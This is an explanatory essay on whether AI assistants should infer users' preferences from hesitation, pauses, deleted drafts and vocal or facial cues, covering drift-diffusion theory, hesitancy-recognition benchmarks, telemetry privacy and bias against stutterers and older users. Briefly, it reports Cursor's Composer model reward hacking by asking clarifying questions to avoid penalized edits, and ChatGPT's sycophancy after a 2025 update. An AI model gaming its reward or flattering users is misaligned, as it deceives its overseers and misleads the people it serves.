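# Should AI Assistants Read Users' Hesitation and Behavioral Cues to Infer What They Want?

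## What it means for an assistant to read hesitation

When people type or speak requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, they also pause, delete half a sentence, ask the same thing twice, or rewrite the answer they got. These are examples of cues. A cue is anything in a user's behavior, other than the literal content of a request, from which someone could infer a state of mind. Hesitation is a type of cue that includes any delay, false start, deletion or hedge before a choice or a message. The word refers only to the behavior, since people can hesitate because they are torn or because something interrupted them. The question is whether an assistant should draw inferences from such cues and, if so, what it may do with them.

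Suppose a user is choosing between two health insurance plans. Plan A costs $310 a month and has a $6,000 deductible, which is the amount the user pays for care each year before the insurer starts paying. Plan B costs $450 a month and has a $1,500 deductible. The user pastes in both plans and asks which one is better for them. The assistant replies with a comparison table. Forty seconds later, the user types "does the cheap one cover", deletes it, and instead rephrases the first question, asking which plan the assistant would pick for someone in their situation if it had to choose.

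OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparisons of plans.

### What the assistant might infer

The assistant might try to work out what the user means by "better." Plan A saves $1,680 a year in monthly payments. If each plan pays everything beyond its deductible, A is cheaper when the year's medical bills are under $3,180, and B is cheaper when they are higher. So "better" could mean cheaper in an ordinary year or less expensive in a bad one, and the table probably didn't settle which the user meant. The repeated question suggests that the first answer missed something, and the deleted fragment hints that it was coverage.

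Some evidence links rewording to missing information. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an assistant that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last wordings of each question that a participant reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The added information was most often scope (a period, a place, a population), followed by a precise technical term, then a preference about the answer itself. The sample covers only three people, and it includes only reworded questions, so it can't show how often a first attempt is good enough.

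An assistant could also use hesitation to infer preference strength, which is how much more a person values one option than another. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who picks a movie over a hike at once, then picks the movie over a museum after a long pause. The choices alone show only that the friend prefers the movie to both alternatives. The pause suggests that the museum came close, so the friend likes museums more than hikes. This inference is based on the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so choices between options of similar value take longer. Under this model, the insurance user's 40 seconds would mean that the two plans are nearly tied, but the user also had a table to read, and nobody knows how much of the time that took.

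Whether the user has decided at all is a separate question from how strongly they prefer an option. Someone can like plan B only slightly and have settled on it, while someone else strongly prefers B but won't commit until a spouse has looked at it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern very like the insurance user's, in which people were idle for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The pattern appeared in nine participants who were solving a quiz with an assistant's help, all of them in groups that relied on the assistant too heavily. The researchers interpreted the pause as a sign of questioning and reconsidering, but they also thought that such users may come to accept the assistant's view over time. The keystrokes alone don't show whether those nine people were undecided or already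 half persuaded.

The three inferences should be considered separately because mistakes about them cause different problems. If the assistant gets the meaning wrong, it answers the wrong question, and the user can usually notice and object. If it misjudges the strength of a preference, it may devote the whole reply to a $140 monthly difference that the user barely cares about. If it wrongly assumes the user has decided, it may start filling in the enrollment form.

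### What it can do with the inference

Whatever it infers, the assistant has four courses open to it.

- It can ignore the cue, and answer the second message as it would have answered a first one.
- It can ask: is the worry the monthly cost, or a large bill in a bad year?
- It can adapt silently. The next reply is shorter, opens with coverage, and contains no mention of the pause or the deleted words.
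- It can press for a decision. Most people in this situation choose plan B, it writes; shall it begin the enrollment?

Ignoring the cue is often not neutral, because the assistant still has to fill the gap with something. Wen and colleagues gave research agents questions with key details removed. The agents struggled to notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's wording and more on what the models had learned in training. The insurance equivalent would be recommending plan A, because it suits the average healthy adult, to someone who is about to have surgery.

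Asking lets the user see the assistant's inference and reject it. Adapting silently avoids an interruption but hides the guess, so if the guess is wrong, the user sees only that the assistant keeps returning to coverage for no clear reason. Pressing the user can be honest. If enrollment closes at midnight, a user who keeps putting off the choice will end up with neither plan, and a good friend would say so. But when the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on plan B, people start to call the same words manipulation, which roughly means influence that works by exploiting a weakness or by staying hidden.

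### How an assistant acquires such habits

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until words such as "right", "around" or "back" become more probable. After this process is repeated over millions of sentences, the model can continue almost any text, including a conversation about deductibles.

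The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT with its chat window, filters and web access. Signs of hesitation such as the 40 seconds and the deleted fragment occur in the app, which can log them as telemetry (records of user behavior such as keystroke timing, clicks and edits). The model normally receives two messages and no trace of what happened between them, unless the developers choose to pass it on.

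Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods developers use to refine the model after this first round of training. The model produces an output, the output gets a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the common variant that uses human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read.

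A model can learn a habit of responding to hesitation without anyone writing a rule about it. If the reward counted completed enrollments, and hesitant users enrolled more often after a nudge, training would make nudges more common in conversations that show hesitation. Something similar has already happened with clarifying questions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, bases part of the reward for its Composer model on the edits the model makes. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This was reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, though from the outside the questions would have looked considerate. Cursor noticed the behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

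Users supply two sorts of evidence for the scores. The first is explicit feedback, which is what they deliberately express about what they want or how they liked an answer, such as a correction or a thumbs-down. Its intent is clear, but it is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever rate an answer. Explicit feedback can also be risky to train on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with, among other changes, an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the assistant became sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward may have contributed, in combination with the other changes.

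Implicit feedback is evidence about what users want, drawn from behavior they did not intend as a rating, and it is much more plentiful than explicit ratings. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and which they reject. The conversion from behavior to reward can be crude. In a similar system, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and the software records a rejection if 10 seconds pass without that keypress. This turns hesitation directly into reward without recording its cause, so a programmer who spends 11 seconds checking a good suggestion leaves the same record as one who thought it was rubbish.

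Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit" for nearly everything users write in reply to an answer, including requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" and outright corrections. Under the definitions used here, a correction is explicit because the user is deliberately saying what was wrong. The insurance user's second message is implicit feedback because the user was asking for an answer, and the assistant has to infer any judgment of the first one.

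### The case for reading cues and the case against

The case for reading hesitation starts from how much people leave out of their requests, sometimes because they don't know what to ask. A user who has never heard of a deductible can't ask about one. The assistant could ask questions instead, but each one uses up some of the user's patience, which recent work on clarifying questions treats as limited. *Asking What Matters* (2026) presents a model for software tasks that matches GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) values each question by its expected effect on the final outcome. Questions can also miss some of what users want. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, points to standards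 that users might not mention even if asked for their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. People routinely read one another's cues. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), indirect cues are central to how people make requests and refusals, and a system that misses them can come across as rigid. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences* that expert teachers notice a student's state and change the pace of the lesson. Similarly, a good insurance broker who saw a client go quiet, begin a question and drop it would ask what was bothering them instead of reading out the table again. It is hard to see why anyone should want an assistant that just reads out the table.

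The case against reading hesitation starts with the deleted fragment, which the user wrote and then decided not to send. An assistant that uses it overrides that decision. Pauses and mouse movements are not decisions, which is why Chang and colleagues could write of preferences that "secretly leak" (their own participants had agreed to the recording). The readings are also often wrong. With mouse and gaze data, their system picked the answer a user preferred 64% of the time, against 55% from the text alone and 50% for a coin toss. Those were hard cases, pairs of competent answers on unfamiliar topics, but choosing between two reasonable insurance plans is hard too. Smiles can also mislead, since Candon and colleagues note that people smile when a robot makes a mistake. Another objection is that whoever detects indecision can profit from it. Gates and colleagues describe a bargaining experiment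 in which players inferred their opponents' preferences partly from how long they took to answer an offer, and changed their own play to take advantage. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* reports research in which people learned another player's preferences from the options and decision times alone, though they predicted best when they also saw the decisions. A company that earns a commission on plan B would have the same kind of advantage over the insurance user, and in every conversation at once, while the user would have no pauses from the company to study in return.

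## Which cues an assistant can observe, and how well machines recognize them

The insurance user left three cues: a reworded question, a 40-second gap and a fragment they never sent. A spoken or video conversation would also have included sighs and glances. The language model receives some of these cues automatically, but others are available only because a company chose to record them.

### Words and clicks

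The text of a user's messages is the least intrusive source of cues, such as hedges like "I guess", repeated questions and contradictions. Users expect an assistant to read what they send, though perhaps not to track how often they hedge. The model can recognize a reworded question only if the earlier version is in the same conversation or in notes that a memory feature carried over from an old one. If a user gives up on a bad answer and starts a new chat, the model usually doesn't have access to the best evidence that the answer was bad.

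The app can also log when a person edits a message, asks for a new answer, stops one halfway, copies a paragraph or leaves. The model typically receives little of this. Editing an earlier message usually starts a new branch from that point, so the model receives only the edited version. Regenerating an answer usually removes the rejected one from the model's input. Copying and leaving don't change the conversation, so they appear only in the app's logs. Developers can still use them to train a later model, as Cursor does with acceptances and rejections.

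People press these buttons to get something done, and probably few think of a click as a statement about their state of mind. Privacy policies mention the recording in general terms. In 2025, OpenAI's policy listed the features people use and the actions they take among the data it collects, and Anthropic's listed the links they click and the pages they view. That wording is broad enough to cover a click on "regenerate", but a user who reads the policy won't learn what the company infers from the click.

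### Timing and unsent text

A server records when each message arrives, so a company can calculate how long a user took to reply without monitoring their typing. The model has no clock, so it has access to these times only if developers include them in its input. Reply time is an unreliable sign of preference outside simple, uninterrupted choices, as the example of the insurance user's 40-second gap showed.

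Keystrokes provide a finer record, because a web page can run code every time someone presses a key in its text box. That code can record the typing rhythm, the deletions or the words themselves, and either keep them in the browser or send them to a server. Most people assume their words leave the device only when they press send, but on the wider web that hasn't been a safe assumption for years.

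The best-known early case comes from Facebook. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (2013), Das and Kramer followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71% of them, at least once, typed five or more characters of a post or comment and then didn't share it within ten minutes. Facebook's servers received only whether someone had entered text, not the text itself. In *Leaky Forms* (2022), Senol, Acar and colleagues studied form fields on ordinary websites. Their crawler visited 100,000 popular sites, typed an email address and left without submitting it. Tracking companies still received the address from 1,844 of the sites when the crawler connected from the European Union, and from 2,950 when it connected from the United States.

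Some AI products need unsent text to work. Cursor's Tab model makes suggestions as the programmer types, so code goes to the company's servers even if the programmer is about to delete it. People who switch on such a feature presumably want that. A chat window with a send button suggests that text stays with the user until they send it. A phrase like "the actions you take" doesn't settle whether it does, because it could cover the act of deleting a sentence with or without the sentence itself. A technically minded user can check a particular product in the network panel of a browser's developer tools, which lists what the page transmits while they type, but they would need to check again whenever the company changes the page.

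A company that wanted to know whether its answers leave people confused could learn most of what it needs by counting abandoned drafts, as Facebook did, without reading them. It would have to read the draft to learn that the insurance user was about to ask about coverage.

### How a voice assistant decides that a silence has ended a turn

Unlike a text assistant, a voice assistant can't ignore pauses, because it has to decide when to start talking. Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared ten languages and found that people answer a question after an average gap of roughly a fifth of a second. That is too short for listeners to have waited for silence, so they predict the end of the sentence.

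The simplest way for a machine to judge that a user has finished speaking is to time the pause. A small program called a voice activity detector classifies each slice of audio as speech or non-speech, and the assistant treats the turn as over once the non-speech lasts longer than a set threshold. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice assistants, the default threshold in 2025 was half a second. A threshold that short causes the assistant to interrupt a user who stops for a second to remember the name of a drug, but raising it to two seconds makes users wait two seconds for every reply.

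A newer method also uses the content of an utterance to estimate whether it sounds complete, so the assistant waits longer after "I'd like the plan with the, um" than after "I'd like plan B." There is still a tradeoff between interrupting speakers who haven't finished and failing to respond to those who have. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors. Moshi, an open model from the French lab Kyutai, started talking in about 98% of the pauses in which the speaker had not finished. Google's Gemini Live did so in only about 31% of such pauses from recorded human conversations, but when the speaker had finished, it failed to take its turn about a third of the time. It interrupted less partly because it was slow to speak in general.

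The timer only has to predict who will speak next, not judge whether the user is in doubt. Whether the pause remains available as a cue depends on how the developers built the system. Many voice assistants convert the audio to text and pass only the text to the language model, and speech recognizers tend to leave out filler words such as "um". *Simple Features and Honest Calibration for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition in Video* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) found that only 7% of the automatic transcripts in a collection of interview videos contained any filler words. But the transcripts had timestamps, so a deleted "um" still left a gap in time between chunks of text. The researchers recovered 16 measurements from those gaps, including the length of the silence just before a word like "but". So a company that keeps only timestamped transcripts still has a good deal of information about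 hesitation.

Other assistants feed the audio straight into the model, which receives pauses, pitch and tone along with the words. Users who speak to a machine expect it to process their words, but they may not expect it to assess how sure they sound. Vocal cues are also hard to interpret. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) cites experiments in which speaking rate and the position of an "um" changed how confident a speaker seemed, but adds that people also use such sounds to plan a sentence or keep their turn to speak.

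### Cameras, and a dataset of people in two minds

Video is the most intrusive channel. An assistant that accepts live video receives whatever the camera captures, and a user who turned it on to show a leaking tap may not have agreed to an analysis of their face. The European Union bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, but cameras and willing users are common enough elsewhere.

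*BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed public test of whether machines can recognize hesitation, covering words, voice and face together. BAH stands for Behavioural Ambivalence/Hesitancy. The researchers designed the test with health coaching in mind, where ambivalence is a main reason people put off or abandon changes such as quitting smoking. They recruited and paid 300 adults from nine Canadian provinces, who recorded themselves on their own devices while an on-screen avatar led them through seven questions. One question, meant to elicit a neutral answer, asked about something they commonly do after waking up. Another asked about something they could have done already but hadn't. Participants didn't know which reaction each question was meant to elicit. They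 could skip questions, and they recorded 1,427 videos averaging 27 seconds, for a total of 10.6 hours.

Three trained annotators marked where ambivalence or hesitancy occurred, using a single label for both because the two look alike in practice. They found it in 778 videos, in 1,504 segments that averaged 4.3 seconds and totaled 1.79 hours. Their codebook defines the state as having competing feelings about a goal or being undecided about doing something. It explicitly excludes hesitation over language or over answering the question.

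An assistant would need to make the same exclusion to tell a user who is unsure about plan B from one who is unsure how to spell "deductible". The annotators had to make this distinction from ambiguous evidence. The cues they noted most often were pauses in the voice, filler sounds in the language, and shifts of gaze in the face. People also pause and use fillers when they are searching for a word.

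The labels are therefore somewhat uncertain. Only one annotator labeled each video, apart from a sample of about ten that several annotators labeled. On that sample, agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.65 for whole videos and 0.41 for single frames. Participants could also rate their own emotional response after each answer, but the researchers did not use those ratings as labels. A system could match every label a trained annotator gave in BAH and still be wrong about how the person in the video felt.

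### What the scores measure

The usual yardstick is called macro-F1, and the system that Gu and colleagues built from transcripts and audio shows how it works. They tested it on 525 videos, of which 318 carried the hesitancy label. Their percentages imply that the system flagged 344 videos and was right about 258 of them, so its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 75%. It found 258 of the 318 hesitant videos, so its recall was 81%. F1 combines the two:

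F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to 78% for the hesitant videos and about 62% for the videos without hesitancy. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 70%. Averaging prevents a system from getting a good score by giving the same answer every time. On these 525 videos, always answering "no" would score 28.3%, always answering "yes" 37.7%, and tossing a coin about 49%.

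ABAW (2026), an international competition on recognizing emotion and behavior, gives an official baseline of 0.2827 for its July challenge on BAH. The baseline system was Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose video and language model that received only the images and a one-line instruction. González-González and colleagues report that it labeled every video "non-ambivalent", which is why it scored lower than random guessing would. When they gave the same model the transcript and a short definition of ambivalence, its score rose to 0.634. Their own trained model, which combined face, voice and transcript, scored 0.593. Single frames were harder to judge. The same three channels scored 0.550 on them, compared with 0.446 for labeling every frame free of hesitancy.

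Competitors have since improved on this. The challenges rank teams on a private test of people whose labels the teams never see. According to *Ambivalence/Hesitancy (AH) Video Recognition Challenge* (2026), a summary by LIVIA, the Montreal laboratory that runs it, five teams submitted predictions in March 2026, and the winner scored 0.7266 by taking a vote among 15 models. The fourth-placed team adapted a 30-billion-parameter model to the task, using sound and images, and reached 0.6748. In July, *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 0.782 for a single system that starts from the transcript and adjusts its interpretation using the voice, the face and the surrounding scene. *CF-Net* (2026), another July entry, scored 0.736. All the July entries used a different private test from the March teams, so scores from the two months are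 only roughly comparable.

These scores are quite uncertain. The July private test had 152 videos from 30 people, and each team's result was the best of up to five attempts. Kumar and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.693 to 0.770 for their score of 0.731 on the larger public test. Scores also drop when models are tested on new people. *Team LEYA in 10th ABAW Competition* (Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-placed March entry, in which one model scored 0.827 on the public test and 0.652 on the private one. Averaging five models raised the private score to 0.714.

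Three of the 2026 teams also scored each channel separately on the public test:

| Team | Transcript | Voice | Face | Combined | Combined, private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryumina and colleagues, March | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.601 | 0.808 | 0.714 |
| Ryumina and colleagues, July | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.613 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| Berhili and colleagues, July | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.758 | not reported |

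The last row comes from *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (Berhili, Ouzar and Boubchir, 2026), which also gives the combined score as 0.739 elsewhere.

In every row, the words carry the most information and the face the least, so the more intrusive cues are the less informative ones. Kumar and colleagues found the same order with a different measure, average precision, which reflects how well a system ranks hesitant videos above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.61 on their test. A model given the transcripts scored 0.81, and a list of 11 countable features, such as the rate of hedges, negations and "but"-type words, scored 0.80. The silences recovered from timestamps scored 0.72. No face or gaze method they tried scored above 0.67. Their explanation is that BAH participants were answering direct questions about their own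 habits, so when they felt torn they mostly said so.

The other channels do raise scores somewhat. In July the full system beat the transcript alone by four points on the private test. The March team's combination of face and background scene scored 0.77 on the public test, higher than their transcript models, but they didn't test it on the private set, where their other models scored much lower. A gain of a few uncertain points is a weak reason to turn on a camera when the assistant already has the user's words.

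### From a test score to a working assistant

A macro-F1 of 0.78 may be usable for some purposes, but hesitation is unusually common in BAH. About 61% of the public test videos contain it, because the researchers wrote questions to provoke it. An assistant that handles recipes and spreadsheet formulas will encounter it far less often.

Gu and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 86 of the 207 videos without hesitancy, a false alarm rate of about 42%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users talking to an assistant are hesitant. With the same error rates, the system would flag 81 of them and about 374 of the others, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Even a better system that judged 80% of both groups correctly would raise 180 false alarms alongside 80 correct flags. Most users will not mind an unneeded offer to explain something again, but an assistant that tries to persuade the users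 it flags will be doing so to many who had no doubts.

The challenge task is also easier than the one an assistant faces. A system only has to detect whether a clip of about half a minute contains hesitation. It doesn't have to locate the moment, which the frame-level scores suggest is much harder, or distinguish being torn between two options from being slow to commit to one. It also doesn't have to identify what the hesitation is about, which is what an assistant most needs to know about the insurance user, since a worry about coverage and a worry about the monthly bill call for different replies. The participants were also talking to a camera about their own lives, whereas someone typing a question about deductibles can delete a hedge before sending it and has less reason to volunteer mixed feelings. The high score for words may therefore not carry over to typed questions, and BAH contains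 no typing to test this on.

### People whose ordinary timing looks like doubt

Every timing cue depends on an assumption about normal timing, and that assumption is wrong for many people. The BAH codebook lists stuttering, which it describes as involuntary repetition of sounds, among its vocal cues. Its entries for most other vocal cues, such as speed, volume and pauses, include an instruction to look for a change from the person's own usual speech, but the entry for stuttering does not. Annotators could check a participant's other videos when a case was ambiguous, which may have prevented some errors. The participant details released with the videos cover age, sex, ethnicity, birthplace, province and student status, but not speech conditions or first language, so researchers can't use them to work out how often a system trained on BAH would mistake a stutter for indecision.

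In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter and found that they wanted to use speech recognition but that it often cut them off or misunderstood them. The researchers then recorded voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter. Most of the failures came from settings chosen for other speakers. When the researchers used a rule suited to this speech for deciding when a speaker had finished, and made other fixes, the system cut people off 79% less often, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 25.4% to 9.9%.

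Second-language speakers pause inside clauses to look for a word, and when they type they delete and retype for the same reason. BAH's annotators were supposed to leave out this hesitation over language, and a keystroke log can't distinguish it from any other kind. Errors in the transcript cause further problems because words are the strongest channel, and a system that counts hedges in a faulty transcript is partly counting the speech recognizer's mistakes. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial recognizers and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones.

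Older adults respond more slowly on many tasks, but not always because they find the choice difficult. Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's choices in experiments and found that much of the slowing on several tasks came from greater caution and slower movement, while the quality of the evidence behind the choices was often about as high as in young adults. An assistant that applied a young adult's timing to a 75-year-old would often mistake slowness for indecision. For some disabled users, timing depends on the equipment. A person who types with an eye tracker may need a minute to enter a sentence they decided on at once, and dictation software delivers text in finished blocks, which hides any hesitation.

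On the BAH data, recognition performance differs somewhat by group. González-González and colleagues trained face-based systems and adapted them to individual participants. Across most methods, the systems did better on women than on men, and they generally did best on people aged 35 to 44 and worst on those aged 25 to 34. Giving a model information about the person doesn't seem to solve the problem. Satyajith (2026) added participants' attributes to the model in *Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition*, found that the benefit did not transfer to new people, and left the attributes out.

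Comparing each person's behavior with their own usual behavior looks more promising. *CF-Net* normalizes its measurements for each speaker, and its score held up on people who were not in its training data. González-González and colleagues adapted their face-based system to each participant, which raised its average frame-level score from 0.489 to 0.542 with unlabeled video of that person and to 0.586 with labeled video. Those scores are still low. An assistant would also have to record a user's pauses to learn that they always pause before answering, so the people whom a general standard misjudges most would have to accept the closest monitoring to be read correctly.

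## How decision time reveals strength of preference, and when it misleads

Decision time has the most developed theory of any behavioral cue. Psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model since the 1970s to explain why people take longer to choose between closely matched options. More recently, researchers who train AI systems have used the model to estimate how strongly people prefer an option from how long they took to choose it. This works well on simulated people, but the evidence from real people judging AI systems' answers is so far limited and discouraging.

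### The model, step by step

Suppose the insurance user understands both plans and only has to choose between them. The user thinks that $140 a month is a lot of money, then that their knee may need surgery, and so on. In the drift-diffusion model, each such consideration moves a running total of evidence up toward plan B or down toward plan A. The total starts at zero and drifts toward the plan the user prefers at an average speed d, with random jitter. The user picks plan B when the total reaches an upper threshold, a, and plan A when it reaches a lower one, −a.

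The drift d is the difference between the plans' utilities, or values to the user, so its size is the preference strength. The threshold a is how much evidence the user wants before committing, which makes it a measure of caution. If the user prefers plan B, so that d is positive, the model gives:

Chance of choosing plan B = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

Mean decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. A near tie therefore takes about a² on average, the longest mean time for a given threshold, and a very strong preference takes about a/d.

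The second formula follows from the first. Code a choice of plan B as +1 and a choice of plan A as −1. The mean choice over many repetitions is the chance of B minus the chance of A, which simplifies to tanh(ad). Every decision ends with the total at a or −a, so the average final total is a × tanh(ad). But the jitter averages out to zero, so the average final total also equals d multiplied by the mean time. Setting the two equal gives the formula for the mean time. If we then divide the mean choice by the mean time, tanh(ad) cancels and leaves:

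d/a = mean choice / mean time

An observer can measure both quantities on the right. People who choose the same option every time, and quickly, get a high value. People who waver or take a long time get a low one. Here are some worked numbers:

| Threshold a | Preference strength d | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 57% | 2.23 | 0.07 |
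| 1.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 95% | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 99.8% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 99.99% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 2.99 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 1.5, a person takes about 2.2 time units to decide when their preference is weak (0.2) and about 1.4 when it is strong (1.0). So within one person, slower decisions tend to be closer ones, but this pattern can fail between people. A cautious person with a threshold of 3 takes about 3.0 units to decide with a strong preference of 1.0, longer than the first person took with a weak one. A company that ranked the two by speed would wrongly conclude that the cautious person had the weaker preference. Dividing choice by time ranks them correctly (0.33 against 0.13), but it still makes the cautious person's preference look half as strong as the same preference in someone with a threshold of 1.5 (0.67).

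In principle, enough repetitions can separate caution from preference. The choices give ad, the ratio gives d/a, and their product is d². For the cautious person, that is 3 × 0.33, or about 1, which is correct. But the person would have to answer the same question many times, and the insurance user chooses a plan once.

A single decision time is also a very noisy measure of preference strength, even when the observer knows the threshold. Under the model, the weak preference has a mean time of 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, while the strong preference has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. The two ranges overlap so much that many quick answers come from people with only a weak preference. Decision time doesn't help identify mistakes either, because for a given person and question, the model predicts the same spread of times whichever option the person chooses.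 A slow choice of plan B is therefore no more likely to be an error than a fast one.

### Why timing adds most when people are quick

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to bandit learning, in which a system repeatedly picks a question, observes the answer and uses it to decide what to ask next. Their system had a fixed amount of time to find a person's favorite option. The usual approach relies only on the formula for choices, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model that developers commonly use to train reward models on human comparisons. Li and colleagues instead used the ratio of choice to time.

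Li and colleagues found that timing adds information mainly when preferences are strong. In the table, people with preference strengths of 2 and 3 pick the option they prefer 99.8% and 99.99% of the time, so fifty answers from each would usually look identical. But the mean time drops by a third, from 0.75 to 0.50. Between strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, by contrast, the choices shift from 57% to 65%, while the mean time changes by only 2%. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose visitors skip nearly every product. The skips all look alike, but a product that someone skips after a pause probably came closer to a sale than one they skip at once.

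Short decision times are the most informative, because long pauses occur where the mean time hardly changes with preference strength. Even in the ideal case, a long pause suggests that two options are close, but not how close they are or which one the user prefers.

To test the method, Li and colleagues used three sets of laboratory data. In one, 42 people chose between gambles that would win them one of two foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times each. In the third, 39 people chose between pairs of snacks. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used the fitted models to simulate answers to the system's questions, running each test 300 times. The system that used response times picked the wrong favorite less often than the one that used only choices. It did about as well without information on how much of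 each response time was spent taking in the question. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, which is the best case for a method that assumes it, so the results show only how much timing would help if the model were right.

The fitted thresholds averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 in the three datasets, with time in seconds, so a typical person would need one or two seconds to settle an exact tie. The highest threshold was 2.47, which implies about six seconds for a tie. That threshold is below the 3 in the table, but the reversal can still happen at lower thresholds. With a threshold of 2.4, a strong preference of 1.0 takes 2.4 seconds, which is longer than the 2.2 seconds for a weak preference at a threshold of 1.5. The lowest thresholds were a little over 0.7, which implies about half a second for a tie. The insurance user's 40-second gap is unlike anything in these data.

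### From simulated times to real ones

Li and colleagues' system chose its own questions and assumed a linear formula for utility. Developers more often train reward models as neural networks, on comparisons they have already collected. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the method to that setting. The method needs a mean response time for every comparison, but most comparisons get only one answer, so the researchers have to estimate the mean. In the simplest version of the method, any error in that estimate directly causes an error in the estimated preference.

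Their method first makes rough estimates of the preference and the mean decision time, then trains the final model with a correction term. This term uses the gap between each observed time and its estimated mean to make small errors in the rough estimates nearly cancel out. In a simulation with 2,000 comparisons and a threshold of 1.5, the mean squared error of the estimated preferences was 18.4 with choices alone, 12.3 with times but no correction, and 9.8 with the correction. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the choice-only error rose from 13.1 to 20.2, because cautious people choose so consistently that their choices reveal little about how strong their preferences are. The corrected error rose only from 9.3 to 10.1.

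Decisions improved less than the estimates of preference strength did. At a threshold of 1.5, the error in estimated strength nearly halved, but the loss from picking the worse of two options fell by only about 18%. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset of AI-generated images. They used real images and prompts but simulated the answers, taking preferences from an existing scoring model and generating choices and decision times with the drift-diffusion model.

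*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) dropped the formula and kept only the order of the times. Suppose one annotator (a person who compares AI answers to produce training data) took 1.2 seconds over one comparison, 1.7 over another and 2.3 over a third. ResponseRank trains the reward model to treat the first as the strongest preference and the third as the weakest. Because it ranks times only within one annotator, a cautious person's high threshold doesn't distort the ranking, as long as it stays about the same from question to question.

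With simulated decision times, ResponseRank matched a baseline trained only on choices while using 61 to 83% as much data. The simulation gave each artificial annotator a random speed, and the benefit depended on accounting for those differences. When the researchers ranked all annotators' times together, they did only slightly better than the baseline. A method that used a fixed formula to convert seconds into preference strength did worse than ignoring the times. ResponseRank's gain was smallest when the researchers generated the times with the drift-diffusion model, because those times were the noisiest.

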